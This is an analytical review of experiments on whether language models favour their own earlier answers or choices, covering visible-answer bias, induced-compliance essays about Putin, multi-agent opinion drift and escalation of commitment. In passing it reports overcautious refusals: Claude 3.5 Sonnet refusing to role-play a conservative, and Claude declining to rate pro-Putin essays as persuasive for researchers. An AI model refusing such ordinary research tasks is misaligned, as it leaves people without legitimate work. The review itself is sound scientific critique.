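Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying them without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right. In some trials they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones.

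Gemma kept only about a quarter of the planted answers, so it was not copying blindly, and in some of those trials the advice also favoured the wrong number. The test is much easier than the latitude task, however. A model that rejects an obvious error could still rely on a visible answer when it does not know which option is right.

Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. Gemma changed 17.2% of its first answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden. The bias persisted, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was smaller than before. The main text reports no significant difference, while a figure caption reports a significant one.

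The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of answers when they were shown and 31.3% when they were hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma is biased toward keeping an answer only when that answer is its own.

However, the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, and the original prompt contained no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the visible answer partly because of this warning. A better test would change only the stated author.

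Researchers disagree about how much authorship matters in general, but a newer result also suggests that it has an effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as the model's own than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 0.076 to 0.222, depending on the confidence measure. The paper also reports gaps of up to 26% in six open-weight models. The experiments did not measure whether the models changed their answers.

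### Disagreement with and without an alternative

The advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment always named an option, so any disagreement came with a suggested answer. Tran (2026) separated the two in *Not One Belief*, using conversations about short factual questions. After the model answered, the user asked again, agreed, objected without offering an alternative, or named a correct or incorrect answer.

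Suggesting a specific answer to the model had by far the largest effect. Correct suggestions fixed many errors, and plausible wrong suggestions turned many correct answers wrong, whether or not the user also told the model that it was wrong. Objecting without suggesting an alternative made answers unstable, turning correct ones wrong without reliably fixing wrong ones.

Tran also looked at 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and still got wrong when asked again. Repeating the questions further corrected two of the answers. Starting a new conversation corrected none, while telling the model the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

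Qwen made the same mistakes in the new conversations, where its earlier answers were no longer in the context, so its persistence on these questions did not depend on seeing those answers. Most likely it had learned something false. Repeating a wrong answer is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a choice-supportive bias. However, Tran had selected errors that were already stable, so this doesn't rule out such a bias on questions where the model is less certain.

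Tran also found that as the user kept talking, the confidence Qwen stated in words fell, while the probability it gave to its answer often rose. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from probabilities, so a model with a large choice-supportive bias by their measure might not express more confidence in words.

### Contradicting a model about health

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested whether a model's internal uncertainty predicts how much it changes its answer when new information contradicts that answer. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four claims were clearly false, four exaggerated a real effect, and four were defensible but stated in absolute terms.

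Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own rating. The researchers attributed that claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and cited one of four levels of evidence for it, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning, then asked it to rate the original claim again.

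Their measure, trust elasticity, is the number of points the model moved towards the contradicting claim, divided by the product of the source level (1 to 4) and the evidence level (1 to 4). A two-point move after a Reddit user cites a pilot study scores 2/(1 × 1) = 2. The same move after the WHO cites a randomised trial scores 2/(4 × 4) = 0.125.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
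|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.728 |

Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were immune to persuasion on clearly false claims. This conclusion is too strong, because dividing by as much as 16 makes large moves look small. The models moved by an average of one to two points on these claims when the source was the WHO, according to the paper's appendix. Some movement would be sensible if the WHO really had published such a finding.

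Parts of the appendix also describe models as becoming more committed to their earlier answers ("backfire") on the absolute claims, although the averages in the table are positive. This is probably because a model that began by agreeing has to move down the scale to be persuaded, and the appendix counts that move as resistance.

The researchers could measure internal uncertainty only in Qwen and Llama. They used entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the seven ratings. Qwen moved slightly more when its stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by its probabilities (a correlation of 0.18). Llama moved slightly more when its entropy changed more (0.19). Each relationship accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust elasticity.

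It is also unclear whether the two models differ. Qwen's movement did not correlate significantly with its change in entropy on the usual measure, but the rank-based correlation, 0.33, was significant. Llama's correlation may be nearly automatic, since a model that changes its rating has often changed its probabilities too.

Qi and Lerman call the process "cognitive dissonance resolution", but their models only read a contradiction, whereas subjects in the classic essay experiments had to argue against their own views. The earlier rating was also visible in every trial, so we can't tell whether the models would have changed their opinions more if it had been hidden.

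### Agents that abandon an assigned opinion

*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) found that when two agents shared an opinion, they often changed sides even though nobody argued against them. If models generally stuck to what they had already said, repeatedly defending the shared opinion should have made these agents hard to shift.

The researchers tested nine models on eight divisive topics in American politics, including abortion, gun control and climate change. In each conversation, two copies of a model received the same strong opinion, liberal or conservative, and exchanged 20 messages. Another model, Llama 3 70B, judged the opinion in each message. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and starting opinion.

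Most of the reversals went from conservative to liberal, and for most models they began within a few messages. When a version of Mixtral discussed climate change, at least one agent switched to the liberal side in 92% of the conservative conversations, and no agent switched the other way in the liberal ones. Nearly all the models had kept to their assigned opinions when the researchers questioned them once, outside a conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play a conservative.

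Forgetting doesn't explain why agents switched, because even the longest conversation filled only about 64% of the model's context. Agents also can't have switched only to agree with their partners, because their partners started out on the same side. *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems (2024)* found that agents tend to look for a midpoint between their own view and their partner's, but this wouldn't make an agent switch when both already hold the same view.

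A more plausible explanation is that the underlying model's leanings gradually override the role. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), agents also drifted towards the model's view while talking to like-minded partners. When the researchers retrained the model to favour Republican positions, the agents' behaviour shifted accordingly. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that retraining made agents hold an assigned opinion more firmly.

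This would also fit the test with even numbers, in which Gemma usually rejected a visible answer that contradicted its stored knowledge. An agent's earlier messages may keep it from changing its position only if they agree with what the model would have said without the role. However, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reports that agents surrounded by similar opinions can become more extreme.

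Coppolillo and colleagues' procedure may have exaggerated the drift. After scoring a message, their software rewrote the agent's instructions to match the opinion it had detected, rather than keeping them fixed for the whole conversation. An agent that softened its position once was then told to hold the softer position, which made a further shift more likely.

Scoring errors matter for the same reason, and because a single message is enough for a conversation to count as a reversal. If a judge misclassifies 2% of messages, it will find at least one false reversal in about a third of 20-message conversations. When the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge instead of Llama, the share of liberal Mixtral conversations with a switch to the conservative side rose from 0% to 30%. The two judges gave nearly identical results for the conservative conversations (92% and 93%), so the drift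 towards liberal views is much better established than any drift the other way.

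## Changing an attitude after writing an essay

Coppolillo and colleagues' agents drifted away from the opinions they had to defend, whereas people often come to believe a position slightly more after arguing for it. Psychologists study this effect with induced-compliance experiments, in which they lead subjects to argue for a position and then measure their attitudes. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar change after writing essays about Vladimir Putin, and the change was larger when the prompt offered a choice of which side to argue. Researchers disagree about whether the act of writing caused the change or whether any one-sided text in the model's context would have had the same effect.

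### Three explanations of attitude change in people

In Festinger and Carlsmith's classic 1959 experiment, people did a tedious task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. They later rated the task from −5 (extremely dull) to 5 (extremely enjoyable). Those paid $1 changed their minds more. Their average rating was 1.35, compared with −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 in a control group, as Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*.

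Festinger explained this with cognitive dissonance. People felt uncomfortable because they knew the task was dull but had called it fun, and deciding that it was fairly enjoyable relieved the discomfort. Those who were paid twenty dollars had a good enough reason for a small lie, so they felt less of this discomfort.

Aronson's self-consistency theory holds that a contradiction matters only when it threatens something people firmly expect of themselves, usually that they are moral or competent. For example, deceiving a stranger for a dollar conflicts with seeing oneself as honest.

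In Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, as an onlooker would, without feeling any discomfort. Someone paid $1 to praise the task concludes that they must have liked it, while someone paid $20 can attribute the praise to the money. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists later accepted that self-perception applies when attitudes are vague and dissonance applies when a belief clearly contradicts an action.

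Free choice matters to all three explanations. People who are ordered to write an essay can attribute it to the order, so they have less conflict to resolve, less reason to think badly of themselves, and less basis for inferring their opinions from it. Buttlar and colleagues recount that early dissonance researchers came to treat choice as necessary for attitude change and as a way to distinguish dissonance from other explanations.

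A larger change in attitude after a free choice doesn't rule out self-perception, however. Suppose half the students at a university support higher fees, and researchers want essays in favour of them. If everyone has to write one, the chance that an essay's author is a supporter remains 50%. If writing is optional, and 95% of supporters but 60% of opponents agree to do it, that chance rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. Students who inferred their own opinions this way would change their attitudes more after a free choice, without feeling any discomfort.

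### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted induced compliance for GPT-4o. Their Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. The conversations about Putin went as follows:

1. The researchers asked for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Putin was either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other.
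2. After the essay, they announced an unrelated task. They told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge.
3. GPT-4o rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no rating could influence another.

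They then combined the four ratings into a standardised score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. The average was 1.035 after favourable essays, −0.002 after neutral ones and −1.033 after hostile ones. GPT-4o had instructions to disregard the essay and had received no new facts about Putin by writing it, so the ratings should have been about the same in all three groups.

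Compared with the neutral group, *d* was 2.16 for favourable essays and 1.80 for hostile ones. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those in human experiments, but repeated runs of one model vary less than people do. In one of their pilot studies, the gap between ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 2.4 points (*d* = 5.9) when GPT-4o wrote under orders and 2.9 points (*d* = 18.8) when it had a nominal choice. The threefold increase in *d* came mostly from less variation between runs.

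In the first pilot, GPT-4o was given a nominal choice of essay and then rated Putin's leadership on a seven-point scale. Its rating was 5.1 after writing a favourable essay, 4.0 after a neutral one and 2.1 after a hostile one. The three-point difference between the favourable and hostile conditions is large, although this pilot lacked the explicit instruction to ignore the essay.

The neutral rating of 4.0 means "neither good nor bad", so neither essay contradicted a strong opinion on this question. Dissonance does not fit this case well, because the classic dissonance experiments had people argue against views they clearly held. Self-perception fits better because it suits vague attitudes.

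An even simpler explanation is that favourable text in the context makes further favourable text more likely, regardless of why the earlier text was written. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect. They reasoned that it should be equally strong whether or not the model had a choice, and designed Study 2 to test this.

### The effect of a nominal choice

Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half the prompts offered GPT-4o a choice, as in Study 1. The other half ordered it to write a particular essay and ended with a demand such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin". The table shows the average standardised ratings.

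| Essay | Under orders | With nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Neutral | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Hostile to Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Choice increased the shift in ratings by almost the same amount after favourable and hostile essays. Relative to the matching neutral group, the shift after favourable essays was 0.946 under orders and 1.236 with choice, a difference of 0.29. The shift after hostile essays was 0.813 under orders and 1.086 with choice, a difference of 0.27. About three quarters of each shift therefore also occurred under orders. Without the neutral comparison, the effect of choice looks uneven, raising ratings after favourable essays by a *d* of 0.98 but lowering those after hostile essays by only 0.25, because ratings after neutral essays were also slightly higher with choice.

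The result for hostile essays is less secure, partly because GPT-4o's verbal and numerical ratings sometimes didn't match. For example, it would describe Putin as a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader, which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The researchers had not planned for this, so they scored the two ratings separately and averaged them for the main analysis. When they compared hostile essays with and without choice, the difference was significant for the average (P = 0.030) and the verbal ratings (P = 0.015), but not for the numerical ratings (P = 0.069). When they also took the neutral essays into account, the difference was significant by all three methods.

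GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it had a choice, and then found them more convincing. To check this, Lehr and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 to rate all 600 essays about Putin. They had meant to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to call the favourable ones persuasive, so they asked instead how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who already agreed with it. Claude also rated each essay's clarity, its positivity towards Putin and its author's apparent opinion of him.

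The differences were small. Favourable essays were more positive when written by choice than under orders (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7). Hostile essays were less negative when written by choice (1.14 against 1.04), which should have weakened their effect on the ratings. Adjusting for all of Claude's ratings reduced the combined effect of choice only from 0.563 to 0.528. Essay quality is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of choice, though Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity and could have missed subtler differences.

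A more serious problem is that the prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The orders were blunt and gave no reason for wanting that particular essay, while the other prompts were polite and explained why the researchers needed one side more than the other. GPT-4o may have responded to the tone or the explanation. A better control would be an equally polite order that gives the same reason.

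The pilot studies also suggest that the effect depends on the details. Lehr and colleagues ran 12 of them and found clear shifts towards the essay throughout, but the effect of choice came and went:

- In the first pilot, choice lowered the rating after hostile essays from 2.88 to 2.10, but did not raise it after favourable ones (5.24 under orders and 5.14 with choice).
- In the third, ChatGPT's memory feature saved a note in every neutral conversation with choice and in none of those without it, which made the results hard to interpret.
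- In the fourth, which was about Xi Jinping and had 20 conversations per condition, choice had no significant effect.
- In the next five, the researchers asked GPT-4o to confirm that it had, or had not, chosen freely before it gave its rating. They count four of these as showing an effect of choice, although in one of the four their most rigorous test was not significant.

Two of the pilots used questions about Putin's leadership style, and neither gave clear evidence that choice mattered. The researchers also suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o partway through the pilots.

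Study 2 was a sensible response to these mixed results. Lehr and colleagues preregistered it, used many more conversations and ran all six conditions in the same accounts on the same days. The effect is therefore unlikely to be spurious for that prompt and that version of GPT-4o. It is much less certain that the effect would appear with a differently worded prompt.

### Essays supplied by the user

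A model has a consistency bias only if it gives extra weight to its own earlier statements. GPT-4o wrote every essay in Lehr and colleagues' experiments, so there were no essays from another source for comparison. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated Study 1 with conversations in which the model wrote the essay and others in which the user supplied it.

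The researchers ran this experiment on the chat website, through the API, and as one block of text with each message labelled as the user's or the model's. In every version, the ratings moved toward the essay's position, whoever had written the essay.

If reading a user's essay about Putin also changes the model's ratings, the model does not need to have argued for anything for its ratings to change. This is a strong objection to treating Study 1 as evidence of a consistency bias. However, the effect could still be larger when the model wrote the essay, because it might give its own essay some additional weight.

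Cummins and colleagues go further and argue that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because both become part of the same context. This claim is too general, because in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Authorship labels are also part of the context, and a model can respond to them.

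Cummins and colleagues also leave the effect of choice unexplained, because they repeated Study 1 but not Study 2. They point out that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown the choice effect to be anything more than that. The pilots make this explanation plausible, but Cummins and colleagues did not test it.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as human. They say they claimed only that it mimics dissonance, and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also announce new data that they believe invalidate the letter's evidence, but the summary of the reply does not describe the data.

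An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would address the disagreement. The model would write half the essays and another writer would write the rest, and the prompt would specify whether the author had chosen the side freely. If choice increased the attitude shift only after the model's own essays, general sensitivity to one-sided text would not be enough to explain it. If choice mattered equally for both authors, the model would be treating a freely written essay as better evidence about Putin or about what to say next.

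### Resembling people or the textbook

Lehr and colleagues consider the effect of choice the most humanlike part of GPT-4o's behaviour, but the largest experiment on people did not find this effect. That experiment was the study of essays about tuition fees described earlier, which Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran in 39 laboratories and reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Some participants wrote against their own opinion with a strong emphasis on choice, some did so with little emphasis on it, and others wrote a neutral essay with a strong emphasis on choice.

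Students who wrote essays arguing for higher fees, against their own opinion, ended up less opposed to them than those who wrote neutral essays, but the high-choice and low-choice groups did not differ significantly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers, one of the researchers, says the change after writing supports the core hypothesis of dissonance theory. Vaidis says the results overall call into question whether induced compliance provides robust evidence for dissonance.

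The missing effect is unlikely to be due to a small sample. The main analysis averaged 1,274 people per condition, enough for a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The replication was based on a 1983 experiment with 10 people per condition, in which a difference had to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about 100 earlier induced-compliance experiments. Most had fewer than 25 people per condition, and none was preregistered. If researchers published mainly their significant results, the literature would contain many large effects even if the true effect were small or absent.

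Critics of the replication point out that students in the low-choice group still reported a moderate sense of freedom, which may have been enough to cause dissonance. Modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, could be one reason they felt free. Sleegers and colleagues reply that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer, and that the researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory.

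Another group reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued against their own view, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. This correlation does not show that feeling free caused the change, because students with strong opinions may both feel less free when writing against them and be harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues accept that the failed replication does not disprove dissonance theory, since it tested only one type of experiment. But the failure does make the effect of choice in people much less certain than textbooks long suggested.

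In this respect GPT-4o is more like the textbook account than like the students in the replication. Its training data very likely include many descriptions of dissonance experiments, and Lehr and colleagues took their offer of a choice from the standard instructions in such studies. They suggest that the model absorbed a human tendency through language. If people do not reliably have that tendency, the model may instead have absorbed psychologists' descriptions of it.

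Lehr and colleagues describe GPT-4o's large shift when ordered to write an essay as atypical of people, but in the replication, students in the low-choice group also changed their attitudes. The causes may differ. Students may have thought of arguments they had not considered before, whereas GPT-4o's training data presumably already included the arguments on both sides.

The evidence for textbook imitation is also indirect, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o recognised the experiment. A test could use an invented politician and an unfamiliar reason for writing the essay, and avoid the usual phrases about choosing freely. If the effect depends on recognising the experiment, it should then shrink or disappear.

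Lehr and colleagues say it is unclear how faithfully GPT-4o's behaviour reflects the mechanisms of human attitude change, and they do not claim that the model is conscious. Yet they conclude that it has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self", reasoning that choice can matter only if there is an agent who chooses.

This conclusion does not follow from an effect of choice alone. In the student-fees example, an onlooker who reads a stranger's essay should also consider whether the stranger had a choice, even though the onlooker's self is not involved. A model trained to predict text could learn the same pattern, since people who freely choose to praise a politician probably go on to rate that politician more highly than people who had to. It would then show an effect of choice when continuing its own side of a conversation, even if it had no drive to be consistent.

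### Agents built to follow each theory

No one seems to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on a model other than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Some other studies of language models, including Qi and Lerman's, use the term "cognitive dissonance" but do not repeat the essay experiment. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), for example, looks for contradictions and rationalisations in answers to open-ended questions.

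Matyas and colleagues come closer, although their agents told a lie about a boring task instead of writing an essay. They used Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, to play invented people with their own personalities and memories. In three versions of the agent, a fixed series of questions before each action represented one of the psychological theories:

- The Festinger agent listed its current attitudes and beliefs and checked them for contradictions. If it found an important one, it considered three ways to resolve it and added the most plausible to its memory.
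- The Aronson agent did the same, but considered only contradictions that threatened its view of itself as moral or competent.
- The Bem agent asked what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in and what such a person would do.

A fourth, minimal agent had no such questions. In the boring-task experiment, each agent turned pegs on a board, then agreed to tell someone named Bob that the task was enjoyable, for either $5 or $200. In the control condition, the agent only agreed to tell Bob about the task. The table shows the agents' average ratings of how enjoyable the task was, from −5 to 5. The people in the 1959 experiment received $1 or $20.

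| | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger agent | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson agent | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem agent | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Minimal agent | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three theory-based agents gave higher ratings after the small payment than after the large one, as people had. Matyas and colleagues report ratings for the minimal agent that were 0.75 and 0.93 points higher in the paid conditions than in the control, although they say that it showed no attitude change in any condition. With 50 simulations per condition, these differences are more than four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

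The minimal agent's attitude did not change more when the reward was smaller. Its results therefore resemble the part of GPT-4o's behaviour that did not depend on choice, where a favourable statement in the context preceded a more favourable rating. They don't show that GPT-4o's choice effect was spurious, because the model, the task and the role-playing instructions were all different.

The success of the other agents is weak evidence for the theories, because the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the classic results appeared. At first many agents enjoyed turning pegs and treated it as a meditation exercise, so the researchers added a memory of finding it tedious. Agents also wanted to help the stressed experimenter regardless of the money, so the researchers repeatedly reminded them how small or generous the payment was. The Festinger agent's prompt included the claim that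 people usually rationalise a completed action instead of reversing it, which is close to the result the theory was supposed to produce.

Matyas and colleagues present this tuning as part of their method. It shows which assumptions a theory needs to produce the classic result. They describe their agents as demonstrations that a mechanism is sufficient, not as precise copies of people. The adjustments also show how much the outcome depended on the setting. When agents rated consumer products, for example, some objected to surveillance or capitalism until the researchers told them to judge only the products' usefulness.

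The theories were easier to tell apart when the agents first wrote about a value that mattered to them. In people, this exercise, called self-affirmation, can reduce later attitude change. It reduced attitude change in the Aronson agent whatever the value was, because the agent's view of itself was already secure. It did so in the Festinger and Bem agents only when the value helped to justify the task, as when an agent wrote about helpfulness before doing the experimenter a favour.

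Researchers could add the same exercise to the essay experiment, using values that either do or do not justify writing for the requested side. If only the justifying values reduced the shift in a model's ratings, that would count against the explanation that the model changes its ratings to protect its self-image. They would need a neutral writing task of the same length as a control, since any extra text between the essay and the questions might weaken the essay's influence.

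## Putting more money into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. Economists describe a closely related mistake, the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because they have spent money on it that they can't recover.

Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a factory and needs another $4 million to finish it. If the finished factory will be worth $3 million, finishing it loses another $1 million, however much the company has already spent. If the factory will be worth $6 million, the company should finish it, even though the whole project will have lost $8 million. Continuing to fund a losing project is therefore a mistake only if the remaining money would do more good elsewhere.

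### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play the financial executive of a company with falling profits. Some of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, saw how it performed over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first. In both groups, the chosen division recovered for some students and declined further for others.

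People invested more in a losing choice when they were responsible for it than when a predecessor was. Sunk costs can't explain this difference, because the company had already spent $10 million in both cases.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, also lists a mixed result from 2022. The human pattern is therefore less certain than its fame suggests, as is the effect of choice on essay writers.

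### o4-mini as the investor

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on four versions of the task, with 6,500 trials in total. The first version closely followed Staw's, with 500 trials per condition. The table shows how much of the $20 million, in millions of dollars, went to the division that had received the first investment.

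| Who made the first choice | Division declined | Division recovered |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The division's performance mattered far more than who had chosen it. After a loss, o4-mini gave the division $0.53 million less if the model had made the first choice itself, the reverse of the human pattern. With 500 trials in each condition, this gap has a 95% interval of about $0.41 million to $0.65 million, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than 3% of the budget.

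The gap may have little to do with responsibility. Staw had students write their names on every page so that they would feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues replaced this with a warning that senior management was watching closely and that the executive's job depended on sound judgment. Only the model that had made the first choice received the warning, which could have made it more cautious about a failing division. The other condition introduced the model as a new executive hired because management was dissatisfied with the previous leadership, which gave the model a different reason to cut the funding.

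The lack of strong escalation is much clearer. In 500 trials, o4-mini never gave more than $8 million to a failing division it had chosen. The model may have recognised the test, however, because the prompts kept the divisions and dates from Staw's study.

### Advice and joint decisions

In the second version, a vice-president had made the first investment alone and asked o4-mini for advice on the next one. He proposed either reinvesting in the same division or switching to the other. The table shows how often Barkett and colleagues counted the model as supporting escalation.

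| Result of the first investment | He proposes reinvesting | He proposes switching |
|---|---|---|
| Division recovered | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Division declined | 0% | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of trials, but that figure averages all four cells. Only one cell, reinvesting after a decline, describes escalation, and the model supported it in none of that cell's 500 trials.

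The other figures are hard to interpret. The text describes them as agreement with the vice-president's plan. If so, o4-mini nearly always wanted to leave a recovering division and usually opposed leaving a declining one. If they instead measure support for the original division, the 85.8% makes sense but the 5.6% does not. The scoring may therefore be unreliable. Even with better scoring, this version could not show commitment to the model's own choice, because the model, as adviser, had no part in the first investment.

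In the third version, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In every trial they were responsible for an investment that had gone badly. Barkett and colleagues counted 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) as escalation when the agents were equals, and 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one agent was a vice-president who made the decision and the other only advised. They conclude that discussion between peers may amplify bias instead of correcting it.

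This would be an important finding for systems in which several agents work together, but the paper does not specify how much money counted as escalation. When o4-mini acted alone after its own losing choice, the average and standard deviation of its allocations imply that it gave the failing division some money in at least 96% of trials, though it never gave more than half. The escalation rate in that version could therefore be anywhere from 0% to almost 100%, depending on the threshold.

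The reported amounts don't resolve this. The column for the average share given to Consumer Products repeats the escalation rates (0.462 and 0.992), which would average 0.728 across all trials, but the paper gives an overall share of 0.487. The two divisions' shares of the $20 million differed by $12.7 million on average, so the failing division could typically have received either about $16 million or about $4 million.

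The labels may even be the wrong way round. According to the paper, about 68 trials in each group would have shown escalation if hierarchy made no difference. Its totals imply 182, and 68 is the number that would *not* have shown escalation. This may only be a slip, but the discussion section also lists this version among those in which the model behaved rationally. The significance test can't show whether the labels are swapped, because it would give the same result either way.

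The design also lacked the comparisons that made Staw's experiment informative. No pair of agents inherited a predecessor's choice or saw its chosen division recover, so agents that favoured one division for some other reason would have looked just as committed.

### An executive with a stake in the failing division

The fourth version produced the clearest preference for a failing division. The prompt described a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over twenty years while its performance declined and a competing division gained momentum. He was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay and might lose his job. His stock options were tied to the failing division. Playing this man, o4-mini divided $50 million between the two divisions and gave the failing one 68.95% on average. It gave that division at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 trials.

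The stock options alone could explain this. If more funding might raise the division's value, the executive has a financial reason to support it. A newly hired executive with the same options would have the same reason. The allocation may be bad for the company, but it need not be a sunk-cost error.

The model may also have been playing the part well. It was prompted to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about his reputation and professional identity, and someone playing that leader convincingly would probably favour his old division. o4-mini had made no investment earlier in the conversation, so it had no choice of its own to defend.

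Barkett and colleagues compare the result only with an even split, which is not what an uninvolved executive would necessarily choose. An experiment could vary the man's history and his options separately:

| | Options in the failing division | Options in the other division |
|---|---|---|
| Championed the failing division | The original prompt | Tests history without the incentive |
| Has just joined the company | Tests the incentive without history | Neither |

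If past commitment matters, the long-serving executive should give the failing division more money than the newcomer does when both have the same options. Even if that happens, the difference might come from the model's prediction of how such a person would behave.

The large number of trials adds little, because they all used the same story. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least about half the answers must have been one of these two figures. Both figures are oddly exact for a free division of $50 million.

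### Seven models and longer reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, using questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a collection of scenarios about business decisions. Each escalation question describes a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then asks on an 11-point percentage scale whether the model intends to change it. One version attributes the decision to the model, and the other attributes it to somebody else.

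This comparison is closer to Staw's than the executive story is, because the versions differ mainly in who made the decision. Suppose a model's answers average 67% for changing its own decision and 60% for changing somebody else's. Its escalation score is −(67 − 60)/100 = −0.07, which is negative because its answers favor changing its own decision more. A human-like model would have a positive score.

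The actual average was −0.070, and all seven models had negative scores. Like o4-mini acting alone, they abandoned a bad decision slightly more readily when it was supposedly their own.

This reversal is not well established, because Kraishan used only five scenarios for each bias. Treating the scenarios as the independent observations gives a p-value of about 0.049, which rises to 0.197 after correcting for the greater chance of a false alarm when testing six biases. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since all seven answered the same questions and an oddity in the wording could have pushed them in the same direction.

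Kraishan also varied the limit on how much reasoning a model could write before answering, between 0 and 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text). None of the six biases changed reliably with the amount of reasoning. On average, the reasoning models' biases were slightly larger than those of the comparison models without reasoning, but this difference was not significant either.

The models' actual reasoning varied much less than the limits did:

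| Model | Average tokens at a limit of 1,024 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

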